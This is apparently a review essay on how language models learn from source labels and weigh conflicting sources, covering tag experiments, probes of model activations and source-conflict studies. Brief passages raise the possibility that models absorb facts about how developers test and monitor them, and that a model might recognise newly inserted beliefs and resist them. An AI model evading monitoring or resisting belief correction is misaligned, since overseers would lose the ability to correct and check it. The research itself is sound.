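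The model could learn who an alias stood for from definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, a random string that stands in for a source. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers in the training data, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers about "abc" described someone who lived in the United Kingdom. Definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model had to connect them through the alias. Each run used different random strings as tags, so the model could learn what they indicated only from this training.

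Fine-tuning had two stages, with different people in each:

| Stage | Tag on the definition | People | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | 1,000 | Yes, agreeing with the definition |
| 1 | Unreliable | 1,000 | Yes, contradicting the definition |
| 1 | No definition, alias in the questions | 400 | Yes |
| 1 | No definition, real name in the questions | 400 | Yes |
| 2 | Reliable | 320 | No |
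| 2 | Unreliable | 320 | No |
| 2 | New tag | 320 | No |
| Test only | No definition | 240 | No |

In the second stage, every definition was correct, even those with the unreliable tag. Averaged over 20 runs, the model still answered questions about the aliases with the reliable tag better. It should have done equally well on both groups if the tag had made no difference.

Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for making more use of one set of definitions in its answers. The training data contained no questions, and the loss on the definitions was practically the same for both tags, so the model had learned to predict both sets about equally well. The difference in use was larger when the researchers asked directly, "What is the name of xyz?", though fewer of those answers were right overall.

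The model still learned something from the definitions tagged as unreliable. The first stage trained it on five questions about each person and held out the sixth for testing. On the held-out questions, the model scored slightly lower for aliases with an unreliable definition than for aliases with no definition, so a false definition did some harm even though five training answers contradicted it.

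When asked directly for the name, the model did better on definitions with a new tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this. On that test, the first stage of training had led the model to do better with the reliable tag than with the unreliable one, but not better than with an unknown one, so it is hard to say that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. When they trained on all the data in a single stage, the model did do better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

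### What strengthens or removes the effect

The effect depends on how accurate the tags are. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the share of first-stage aliases whose tag correctly marked the definition as correct or false. At 50%, the tags carried no information, and how well the model absorbed a definition depended only on whether it agreed with the training questions. As the share rose, the difference in absorption between the two tags grew. At 95%, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions and supported the correct ones.

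The effect also depends on word order. Of the six possible orders for a definition's three parts, only the two that end with the person's name showed a clear effect. This fits the reversal curse, an earlier finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". The test questions give the alias and ask about the person, so the model needs training in going from the alias to the name.

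Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size. This may be partly because the task requires background knowledge, for example that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. GPT-Neo and Llama 2 models also showed the effect, but on a harder set of questions about films, books and other creative works, only the largest GPT-Neo model did. The paper also counts T5, a model with a different architecture, as a successful replication. According to the appendix, however, T5's accuracy fell during one version of the training, and in the two-stage version the effect was missing on the creative works.

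The effect can appear without pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on a puzzle in which each alias stood for a number and the questions asked whether that number appeared in a list. The effect was weak but statistically clear over 50 runs. It disappeared when they gave the network more training questions about each alias, because the network could then work out nearly all the answers without the definitions. They also found the effect in an image-recognition network.

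Larger batches, which mean more examples between weight updates, weakened the effect. With about 16,000 examples per batch, nearly the whole training set, it almost disappeared. But the model's accuracy also fell on every kind of question, so the effect may have faded just because the model learned less overall.

### Gradient alignment

Krasheninnikov and colleagues examined two possible mechanisms. One concerns the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how quickly the loss on an example would rise if that weight increased. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. In plain gradient descent with step size η, training on a definition D changes the loss on a question Q by about

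−η · ‖∇D‖ · ‖∇Q‖ · cos θ,

where ∇D and ∇Q are the two gradients, ‖ ‖ is the length of a gradient, and θ is the angle between them. If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0, and the answer stays the same.

To measure this alignment, the researchers averaged the cosine over n definitions and the k questions about each:

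(1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ cos(∇Dᵢ, ∇Qᵢⱼ).

Alignment, calculated during the first stage on second-stage definitions that the model had not yet trained on, was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The first stage had thus brought the weights to a point where learning such a definition would improve the answers more.

It is less clear why the first stage does this. Earlier theoretical work found that training with small batches favours weights where different examples have similar gradients. This may explain the effect, since aligning the gradients of definitions and answers does no harm when they agree, as they do with the reliable tag, but would make the model's answers worse with the unreliable tag. The effect is weaker in large batches, which fits this explanation, but accuracy also falls generally, so the result is poor evidence for it.

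The alignment result also nearly restates the effect. If a step on a definition improves the answers to related questions, the model is internalising the definition by the paper's own standard. The measurement usefully shows that the weights have already changed before the second stage begins, but not what caused the change. Direction may not be the only factor, because the gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were also longer, and by the formula above, a longer gradient makes each step change the answers more.

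### Selective retrieval

The other proposed mechanism operates when the model answers. In the first stage, the model might store definitions slightly differently depending on their tag and learn to retrieve only the reliable ones. It would then store and retrieve the new definitions in the same way.

To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model questions about first-stage aliases and trained linear probes on its activations to predict whether an alias had a definition and, if so, which tag the definition carried. The probes did no better than guessing when definitions used the standard order of tag, alias and name, but they succeeded when the order was alias, tag and name. Yet the model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag in both orders.

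The reversal curse suggests why the order affects the probe results. When the alias comes first, the model has to predict the tag from it during training and so learns the connection, but it gets no such practice when the tag comes first. Similarly, Khalifa and colleagues found that the model they trained to cite did so only after practising the step from a fact to an identifier.

In the standard order, the model therefore probably doesn't retrieve an alias's tag to determine whether to use the definition. In a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper, Krasheninnikov calls the retrieval hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated". A modified version could still be true if the model retrieves only from where it stores reliable definitions and gets noise when nothing is stored there. But a probe should then distinguish noise from a stored definition, unless the information has a form that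 a linear probe can't detect.

Krasheninnikov argues that even if the model learned that one tag means "is" and the other "isn't", this wouldn't explain why a tag's meaning would change what the model learns from a new example. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a related interpretation, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain why other training data agree with it. The behaviour fits this interpretation, but it doesn't on its own show that the model represents reliability, because aligned gradients could produce the same answers without such a representation.

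### Agreement with other text

Two other experiments with invented sources also found that models favour a source that agrees with the rest of the data. In *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two made-up publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained descriptions without a source, and the researchers controlled how many of these matched TechNews. They then asked what the other 20 chatbots do:

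| Unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

This effect is far larger than the one in Pythia, but the test is easier because the model only had to repeat one of two descriptions. It could have learned both equally well, noticed that unattributed descriptions usually follow TechNews, and given TechNews's description. When the researchers asked the model to behave like the chatbot instead of recalling the description, their early results were inconclusive.

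Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of invented people, using equal numbers of texts in two styles. The model gave a higher probability to the newspaper version than to the novel version in 63.9% of comparisons, and to the correctly spelled version than to the poorly spelled one in 59.5%. Both preferences look sensible. Newspapers, for example, are usually more accurate than novels about people's lives.

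To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues began some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. For some people, they added biographies without a source, most of which agreed with one group of newspapers. When the newspapers disagreed about other people, the model favored the group that most of the unsourced biographies had agreed with. It had almost no preference when equal numbers agreed with each group. The results were the same when the groups differed only in whether the volume number of an invented periodical was below or above 1,000, so the model can use more than a familiar name.

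Majority support could also override a preference the model had learned in pretraining. When nine out of ten supporting texts agreed with the novels, the model came to prefer novels to newspapers. Agreement can therefore create and reverse a preference during fine-tuning. It plausibly produced the original preference too, but Li and colleagues did not test that by pretraining a model on altered data.

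### Useful means repeated

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran the experiment that Gao and colleagues cite to explain why web addresses speed up training. They generated biographies of invented people, trained models from scratch on them, and estimated how many bits of biographical information each model stored. When each fact appeared 100 times, a model stored about one bit per parameter.

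They then made seven-eighths of the training text "junk", which consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people. In some runs, they put a special token in front of every useful biography. The table gives the capacity for useful facts as a share of what models achieved with 100 appearances and no junk:

| Other text in training | Marker on useful text | Appearances of each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
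|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 100% |
| 100 million people | No | 100 | As low as 5% |
| 100 million people | No | 300 | 33% |
| 100 million people | No | 1,000 | 77% |
| 100 million people | Yes | 100 | 50% |
| 100 million people | Yes | 300 | 100% |
| 1,000 people | No | 100 | 100% |

The marker raised capacity about tenfold at 100 appearances, although nobody had told the model what it meant. The harm came from the huge number of facts that were rarely repeated, rather than from the amount of other text. In the last row, the other text repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people and did no damage.

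"Useful" in this experiment means repeated, not true, so the marker indicated which facts would come up again. The same program invented the useful and junk people, and their biographies used the same kinds of sentences, so neither group was more accurate. With 200,000 useful people, each useful biography appeared 100 times in varied wording, while each junk person appeared about 1.4 times on average. (The paper gives 0.2, apparently because the calculation leaves out the fact that there was seven times as much junk.)

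Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that putting domain names in front of web pages would greatly increase what a model can store. That goes beyond their experiment, in which one marker perfectly separated useful text from junk. Real websites mix facts that appear everywhere with facts that appear once. The experiment also counted text as useful when its facts were repeated often, so a true finding that appears only in a specialist journal would be junk, while a popular site whose errors thousands of other pages copy would be useful.

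Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested something closer to reliability, because their tags indicated whether a definition agreed with other training data. But if the answers in that data had been consistently false, definitions that matched them would have had the same advantage. Something similar may happen with real sources, since *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are more sensitive to a source's popularity than to its reliability.

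A simple calculation shows how far usefulness and truth can separate. Suppose that nine out of ten pages on some subject repeat a myth and the tenth corrects it. If a model gives the myth a probability p, its average loss on this point is

−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.9. A site that always states the myth agrees with nine out of ten other pages, and a site that always corrects it agrees with one. Without other evidence that connects the subject to the facts, the training loss makes the first site the more useful source.

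### Consistent falsehoods

Krasheninnikov and colleagues hope that developers could use the effect against misinformation, by fine-tuning a model on carefully checked data under a tag for reliable text. But they warn that conspiracy theories, common misunderstandings and widespread social biases could also seem reliable if enough of the training data supports them. They also raise a more direct risk to AI safety. If models internalise whatever seems broadly useful, they may absorb facts about how developers test and monitor them, which could be a reason to remove texts containing those facts from the training data.

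Ordinary training offers only limited protection against a consistent falsehood, as Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found with models trained from scratch. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 mathematics problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and no label marked which was which. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

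P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false)),

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% to the correct solution. When the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, it assigned the correct solution only 48.8%. Most of that shortfall from 50% was due to the false solutions being slightly shorter. In related tests on models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution received about 55% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against the false rule. A model can learn a false rule just as it learns a true one, because the rule, unlike a random error, makes the false solution predictable from the problem.

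In one exception, the false rule changed only the first multiplication in a calculation and left the rest correct, and the 86-million-parameter model still favoured the correct solution in 55.6% of comparisons. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The main result carried over to Wikipedia paragraphs in which one fixed scheme replaced the names, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. The share of false solutions also affected the models' preference. In the mathematics experiments, when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons.

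These models received no source labels. In principle, labels could help if they let a model separate sources that share a false system from sources that other evidence supports. They could also make matters worse if most of the text available for checking a source repeats the same falsehood.

Experiments with invented tags can't show which of these would happen on the web. Pythia was trained with two tags and went through the first-stage data 20 times, whereas a pretraining corpus covers millions of sites and models often train on each page only once. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call testing on real training data an important next step. One could take a model pretrained with web addresses and train it further on invented facts in identical wording, half preceded by the addresses of accurate sites and half by those of inaccurate sites on the same subjects. If the model later used the facts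 attributed to accurate sites more often, the effect would extend beyond toy data.

If models do learn more from sources that proved reliable, a publisher could exploit this by printing accurate, widely repeated facts for years and then adding a few false ones. In the test with tags that were right 95% of the time, the reliable tag's good record also made the model more likely to learn its false definitions.

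## What can be read about sources from a model's internal activations

The experiments with invented tags and newspapers mostly measured what models answered. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. In these activations they have found signs of roughly when a model learned about a person, how reputable a named newspaper is, and whether a text describes a suitable method. They have not found a general sign of whether a text's statistics are valid, and nobody seems to have tested whether training with source labels makes a source's reliability easier to read from the activations.

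### How a linear probe works

After each layer, a model has a list of several thousand numbers, h, for every token. To find out whether these numbers show, for example, whether a text comes from a newspaper or a novel, researchers collect them for many texts whose origin they know. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. In a common version, logistic regression, it turns the sum into a probability:

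p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)).

An algorithm adjusts the weights w and the constant b, without changing the model, until the probe predicts the known answers well. The weights of a simpler probe are the average activations for newspapers minus the average activations for novels.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly by chance, so researchers test it on examples they held back. They report its accuracy or its AUC, the probability that it gives a random text from a newspaper a higher score than a random text from a novel. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe can still score well without detecting the source itself. For example, if every newspaper text begins with a date, the probe may have learned to detect dates.

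A probe that detects information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. *The Right Source Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example with models that answer questions about speech. When asked about a purple suitcase, a model called MOSS chose orange, the colour of a backpack in another utterance. In 79% of 617 such errors, three probes together identified the relevant utterance and the option that matched each utterance, so the activations contained the information needed for the right answer.

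In the Pythia experiments, the tags affected what the model learned even where probes could not detect them, so a failed probe doesn't show that the tags had no effect.

### What an intervention adds

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers change its activations and see whether its answer changes. In steering, they add a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations. In patching, they replace the activations for one text with those for another.

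The best direction for a probe may be a poor one for steering. Suppose a true statement raises one activation by 1, while the length of the text shifts that activation and a second one by the same amount, which varies widely between texts. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, because this cancels the effect of length. But the second activation does not depend on whether the statement is true, so changing it may have little effect on the model's answer.

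Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found such a difference in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probe for truthfulness was much better than the simple difference between averages at telling true from false, but it shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much. For positive and negative reviews, the two steered about equally well.

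Interventions need controls too, because almost any large enough change affects some answers. Sadeghi and Becker steered the three models towards saying "I don't know" on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. This raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the increase came from the chosen direction.

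### When a model learned about a person

*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) tested whether a model's activations show when it learned something. As in the tag experiments, the training data were questions and answers about famous people under made-up aliases. The researchers divided 16,000 people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on one group after another, going through each group's data five times. The groups had the same kinds of questions, so they differed only in training order.

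The researchers then gave the finished model a new question about each alias, such as what it stands for, and collected the activations. They trained a probe on 80% of the people in the first and last groups and tested it on the remaining 20%. It identified the correct group more than 90% of the time. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", and more varied wording, accuracy was about 80%. The probe did no better than guessing if the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, or had not been fine-tuned at all.

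The model could also learn to report this information. The researchers further trained a version that had been trained on only two groups to say which stage an alias came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases left out of this further training, compared with 50% for guessing. They don't claim that a model uses the information without such training.

The probe might have succeeded because recent training produces larger activations or more confident predictions. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed six statistics on the size and spread of the activations and seven on the model's output, such as the uncertainty of its prediction. They chose training examples for the probe so that every combination of the six activation statistics was equally common in both groups, and did the same separately for the seven output statistics. For most of the last ten token positions,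 this balancing lowered accuracy no more than training on a random sample of the same size did.

They also balanced the probabilities the model gave to the preceding tokens, which determine its loss on the question, but this had almost no effect at most positions. Balancing the uncertainty and variety of 20 sampled continuations lowered the probe's accuracy by several points, but it still did much better than chance.

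These checks show that no single set of measurements fully explains the result, but a combination of them still might. The probe may also be detecting how well the model remembers an alias rather than how recently it learned it. When the researchers trained on one group 15 times instead of five, its average activations moved further in the "recent" direction. Training on an old group again moved its average activations to the most recent position, which fits both explanations. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, every group was equally recent, yet a probe could still tell the first from the last with about 63% accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open what the activations encode.

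The probes detect the training stage, which would reveal the publisher only if a developer trained on one publisher at a time, and developers normally shuffle their data. The signal is also tied more to people than to individual facts. When every person appeared in two stages, with different questions in each, probes identified the stage of a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and that signal disappeared after mixed training. Such a probe would therefore be little help in determining which of two articles about the same person taught a model a date.

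*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used activations to compare a model's output with different kinds of training source. The researchers collected activations from 12,738 documents in eight source groups. For each point in the model's response, they counted how many of the ten closest matches came from each group. They say this measures similarity, not how much a source contributed to the response.

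*Fresh in Memory* may matter more for attempts to change a model's beliefs through further training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask whether a model could use recency to recognise newly inserted beliefs and resist them. No experiment has shown a model doing this.

### The reputation of a news outlet

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, studied vision-language models, which process images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral articles, on subjects such as a reservoir and a railway, and put the name of one of eight news outlets at the top. They then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. The model's score for an outlet is its logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No", averaged over the articles. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, supplied the comparison:

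| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check (0 is most factual) | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 0.0 | 5.80 |
| The New York Times | 1.4 | 6.32 |
| The Guardian | 1.8 | 4.42 |
| BBC | 2.1 | 3.91 |
| The Sun | 5.0 | −0.66 |
| Daily Mirror | 6.0 | 1.06 |
| Daily Mail | 7.1 | 1.48 |
| National Enquirer | 8.0 | −4.59 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.88, but most of this comes from the choice of outlets. Liao and Cao picked four outlets with high ratings and four with low ones. If the model had separated the two groups and ordered the outlets within each group at random, the correlation would still have averaged 0.76. The model ranked the Sun, the Mirror and the Mail in the opposite order to the website. Liao and Cao also call the ratings contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and treat agreement with them as agreement with one professional standard. The comparison shows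 that the model separates reputable outlets from tabloids, but does not show that its ranking reflects how often each outlet is right.

The page design differed too, with the first four outlets always in a broadsheet layout and the other four always in a tabloid layout. Without any outlet name, the broadsheet layout scored about one point higher, which is small compared with the 5.8-point difference between the two groups' average scores.

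A probe trained to separate the two groups did so perfectly at every layer, even the first. The first layer has done very little processing, so this suggested that the probe was relying on the outlets' names. Liao and Cao tested this by giving each outlet a random label, and probes learned those labels with 64% accuracy on average. They therefore trained a different probe on seven outlets to predict the model's score for the eighth. It worked best at layer 19 of 28, where it explained 79% of the variation in scores.

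The researchers then used patching. They took the activations at the last token of a page from the Daily Mail and put them into the same article from the National Enquirer, which had the same layout. They measured the effect as

T = (score after the swap − Enquirer's score) / (Daily Mail's score − Enquirer's score).

T = 0 means the swap has no effect, and T = 1 means the Enquirer page receives the Daily Mail's score. T was at most 0.05 up to layer 18, then rose to 0.37 at layer 19, 0.54 at layer 20 and 0.85 at layer 21. Liao and Cao conclude that the credibility judgement forms in layers 19 to 21. T rose similarly in InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, at about the same relative depth.

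However, the swap affected only the last token, where the model produces its answer. An outlet's reputation could already be present in earlier layers at the tokens for its name. The patching therefore shows where this information reaches the answer, but not necessarily where the model first retrieves it.

Liao and Cao steered the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They chose a feature that was active for the Enquirer, the Sun and the Mirror. Adding it to the activations for the New York Times lowered the score by 3.6 points. They then took articles with anonymous sources and sensational wording and added the feature only to the pages from the four reputable outlets. The difference between the two groups fell by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44 points. The feature also lowered the scores of reputable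 outlets that they had not used to choose it.

The feature affects the model's answer, but it may not represent reputation. Liao and Cao selected it because it correlated with the answers, and they added it only to pages from reputable outlets. A feature that simply made "No" more likely would also have narrowed the difference.

The outlet's name affected the score about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the article's sourcing. Liao and Cao see this as misplaced deference to the outlet. But they had asked the model whether the *source* was credible, and an outlet's reputation is relevant to that. When they told the model to weigh only the evidence in the article, the score difference between the two groups of outlets fell by 89%.

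A web address can have a similar effect to a name. In four of the seven models tested, whether a browser's address bar showed nytimes.com or infowars.com mattered more than the quality of the sourcing.

### Suitable methods and valid statistics

A reputable outlet can publish an unsound text, so Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, varied the evidence a source gave instead of the source's name. They showed models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease. One source, an analyst, described either a suitable method or an unsuitable one full of technical terms. The suitable method came with valid statistics, impossible statistics, or none.

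In one case, the analyst reported 75% retention among 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. For a sample of this size, the interval should extend about

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017

on either side, or from 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is almost 60 times too narrow.

Pradhan and Goley tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. When asked to review this claim on its own, the models identified its flaw 95% to 100% of the time. Five of the six usually identified the flaw in the disease estimate, an implausibly high correlation, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. No model found the flaw in the advertising claim more than 23% of the time. Every model also criticised every valid claim, so these reviews make the models look somewhat more discerning than they are.

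In the chat, the researchers measured how far a model's estimate moved from the average of the other sources towards the analyst's figure. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, Opus 4.5's estimate moved 68% of the way with valid statistics and 67% with impossible ones. Across all models and subjects, adding impossible statistics to a suitable method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

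Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources. Their results for separate subjects give a more mixed picture. The table shows the analyst's share of the total influence of the four sources, where equal weight would be 25%:

| Model | Retention: no statistics | Retention: valid | Retention: impossible | Disease: no statistics | Disease: valid | Disease: impossible |
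|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Qwen 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

On retention, every model gave less weight to impossible statistics than to valid ones. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 responded almost exactly as if they had been given no statistics, which Pradhan and Goley describe as the rational response. On disease, every model gave the impossible statistics more weight than the valid ones, although five of the six could usually find the flaw when asked. The disease results therefore support the paper's conclusion best. The advertising results can't show that models failed to use their ability to find the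 flaw, because they mostly lacked that ability.

The models' written reasoning also contains some knowledge that they don't use. Sonnet described a confidence interval as suspiciously narrow but still gave the analyst significant weight. Instructing Opus to check for specific statistical flaws reduced its reliance on impossible statistics by 0.39, but also reduced its reliance on valid ones by 0.18.

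### What the probes found in Qwen and OLMo

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on activations from Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think at the last token of the prompt. They trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another, because a probe that detects sound methods or valid statistics in general should work on both. At layer 8 of 64, probes trained to separate suitable from unsuitable methods had an average AUC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes trained to separate valid from impossible statistics averaged 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe on the statistics.

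The result for methods held up in several checks. The descriptions of unsuitable methods shared at most 17% of their words between subjects, and their density of technical terms was higher than that of suitable methods in some subjects and lower in others. Removing the effect of text length lowered the AUC in OLMo from 0.92 to 0.79. The probe might be detecting writing style, or it might be detecting whether the method fits the problem, which would be one part of soundness. The experiment had too few templates per subject to tell which.

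When the models received the analyst's claim alone, the probes for valid statistics had an average AUC of 0.40 in Qwen and 0.46 in OLMo, below chance. The averages rise to 0.87 and 0.88 if a probe that is consistently wrong also counts as successful. In both models, the probe trained on disease ranked the valid and impossible statistics in the other two subjects exactly backwards, for an AUC of 0. The activations separate valid from impossible statistics within a subject, but this may reflect differences in the text. For example, the impossible retention claim also included an extra number.

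In the chat with four sources, the adjusted figures fell to 0.52 and 0.56. Some of the information was still present, because a probe trained and tested only on retention had an AUC of 0.995 in OLMo. But the probes did not find a sign of validity that works for more than one subject.

To test whether the analyst's description affected the estimate, Pradhan and Goley disrupted its tokens with random noise, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. In Qwen, restoring the description in early layers recovered much of the original estimate, and the pattern was nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics. The description therefore affects the estimate. But the experiment altered the activations for the description's words, not the direction the probe had found, so it doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

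### Origin, reputation and reliability

The evidence is best for reputation. Models associate well-known outlets with different levels of credibility, and patching shows that the activations carrying this difference affect the answer. Probes for origin have recovered only the rough order in which a model was trained on its data, in small fine-tuning experiments, and not a publisher or document. Probes for soundness have found a signal for suitable-sounding methods that generalizes across subjects, but no such signal for valid statistics.

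Other attempts to find a general sign of trust have had modest results. In *Do You Trust Me?* (2026), the best probes for trustworthiness reached 62% to 67% accuracy in three models. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) tested whether directions for a source's authority influence which source a model follows, and reported that they transferred only weakly between tasks. It notes that a shared representation might still exist in a form that a single direction can't capture.

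None of this shows whether training with web addresses or other labels helps a model represent reliability. The closest evidence is the quality probe of Fan and colleagues, which did better on models trained with web addresses than on an ordinary model. But "quality" there meant educational value, as scored by a classifier trained on another language model's ratings, and a clear, well-organised lesson can score highly even if it is wrong. In their earlier paper, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi recommend comparing the activations of models trained with and without labels to find out why addresses help.

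A direct test would use accurate and inaccurate websites that cover the same subjects in a similar style. Researchers could train a probe on some sites and test it on the others, repeating this for a model trained with addresses and one trained without them. The test would have to omit the addresses, since the probe could otherwise rely on the sites' names. If the probe did better on the model trained with addresses, patching could then show whether that model uses the distinction between accurate and inaccurate sites when it answers.

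## How models weigh named sources that disagree

Language models with no special training about sources already treat the same claim differently depending on who it is attributed to. Source-aware training has to improve on this baseline. The models tend to follow governments and newspapers over individuals, but simply repeating a claim can override this preference. They can also judge the reliability of news sites, but their answers don't fully reflect this ability.

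### When a name is evidence

Following the more reliable source is often right. Suppose two sources contradict each other, exactly one of them is right, and there is no other evidence. If the first is right with probability r₁, the second with probability r₂, and their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the first are

r₁/(1 − r₁) · (1 − r₂)/r₂.

If a government registry that is right 90% of the time disagrees with an anonymous user who is right 60% of the time, the odds favour the registry by 6 to 1. A second user who independently agreed with the first would lower the odds to 4 to 1, and it would take six independent users in total to outweigh the registry. A second copy of the first user's post should not change the odds.

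The probabilities have to describe how reliable each source is on the particular subject. A source's name is informative only about what the text leaves open. If two hotel listings both state the price, the booking site's name adds little information about it. Deferring to a name is a bias when the name doesn't predict accuracy, or when the model gives it more weight than better evidence in the text.

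### Conflicts between invented sources

Early work on conflicting evidence did not name the sources. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 pairs of web passages that disagreed, for example on whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models mostly followed the passage that was more relevant to the question. Adding scientific references to a passage did not make it more convincing to the models, but adding an opening sentence that said the passage was about the question did.

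Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the names themselves. They used invented people, buildings and products, so that no model could know the answers, and made 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality. They asked 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, which of the two answers was right. They then asked again with an invented source above each table: a government agency, a newspaper, a person or a social media user. Their measure is

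P(A | tables and sources) − P(A | tables only),

the change in the probability of answer A when the names appear. They showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour one position.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals, with people and social media users about equal. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between the models' rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), averaged 0.74. The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

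The order is reasonable for a question about someone's date of birth, but the models picked an answer too readily. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", 12 of the 13 models gave it less than half the probability, even when the sources were named. Three OLMo 2 models gave it about 1% or less.

The source a model says is more credible isn't reliably the one it will follow. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their choices for 15 pairs of source types in each of the 13 models, or 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the choices but stronger. In 38, about one in five, the model significantly preferred one source when choosing an answer and the other when asked about credibility. Wan and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in older models, whose ratings of how convincing a passage was had little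 to do with which passage they followed.

### Repetition against authority

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a claim from social media that appeared in one of three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points |
| Same table twice, from two users | 33.9 points |
| One table, naming two users | 6.2 points |

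When the table appeared twice, every model switched to the social media claim, even if both copies came from the same user. When the table appeared once under two names, the models kept their preference for the government. By the rule above, the first row should show no change, and the second and third should be alike because both have two users. The models evidently responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of sources.

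Telling models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases did not restore the original order. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities for a repeated table as the original model gave when the table appeared once. The training sources were newspapers and people, and the test sources were governments and social media users. Combined with a prompt about credibility, fine-tuning cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points. Because the method preserves a model's existing preferences, it would also preserve mistaken ones. The test is also artificial, because identical tables are easier to remove from search results than paraphrases of the same rumour.

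### Separating the name from the content

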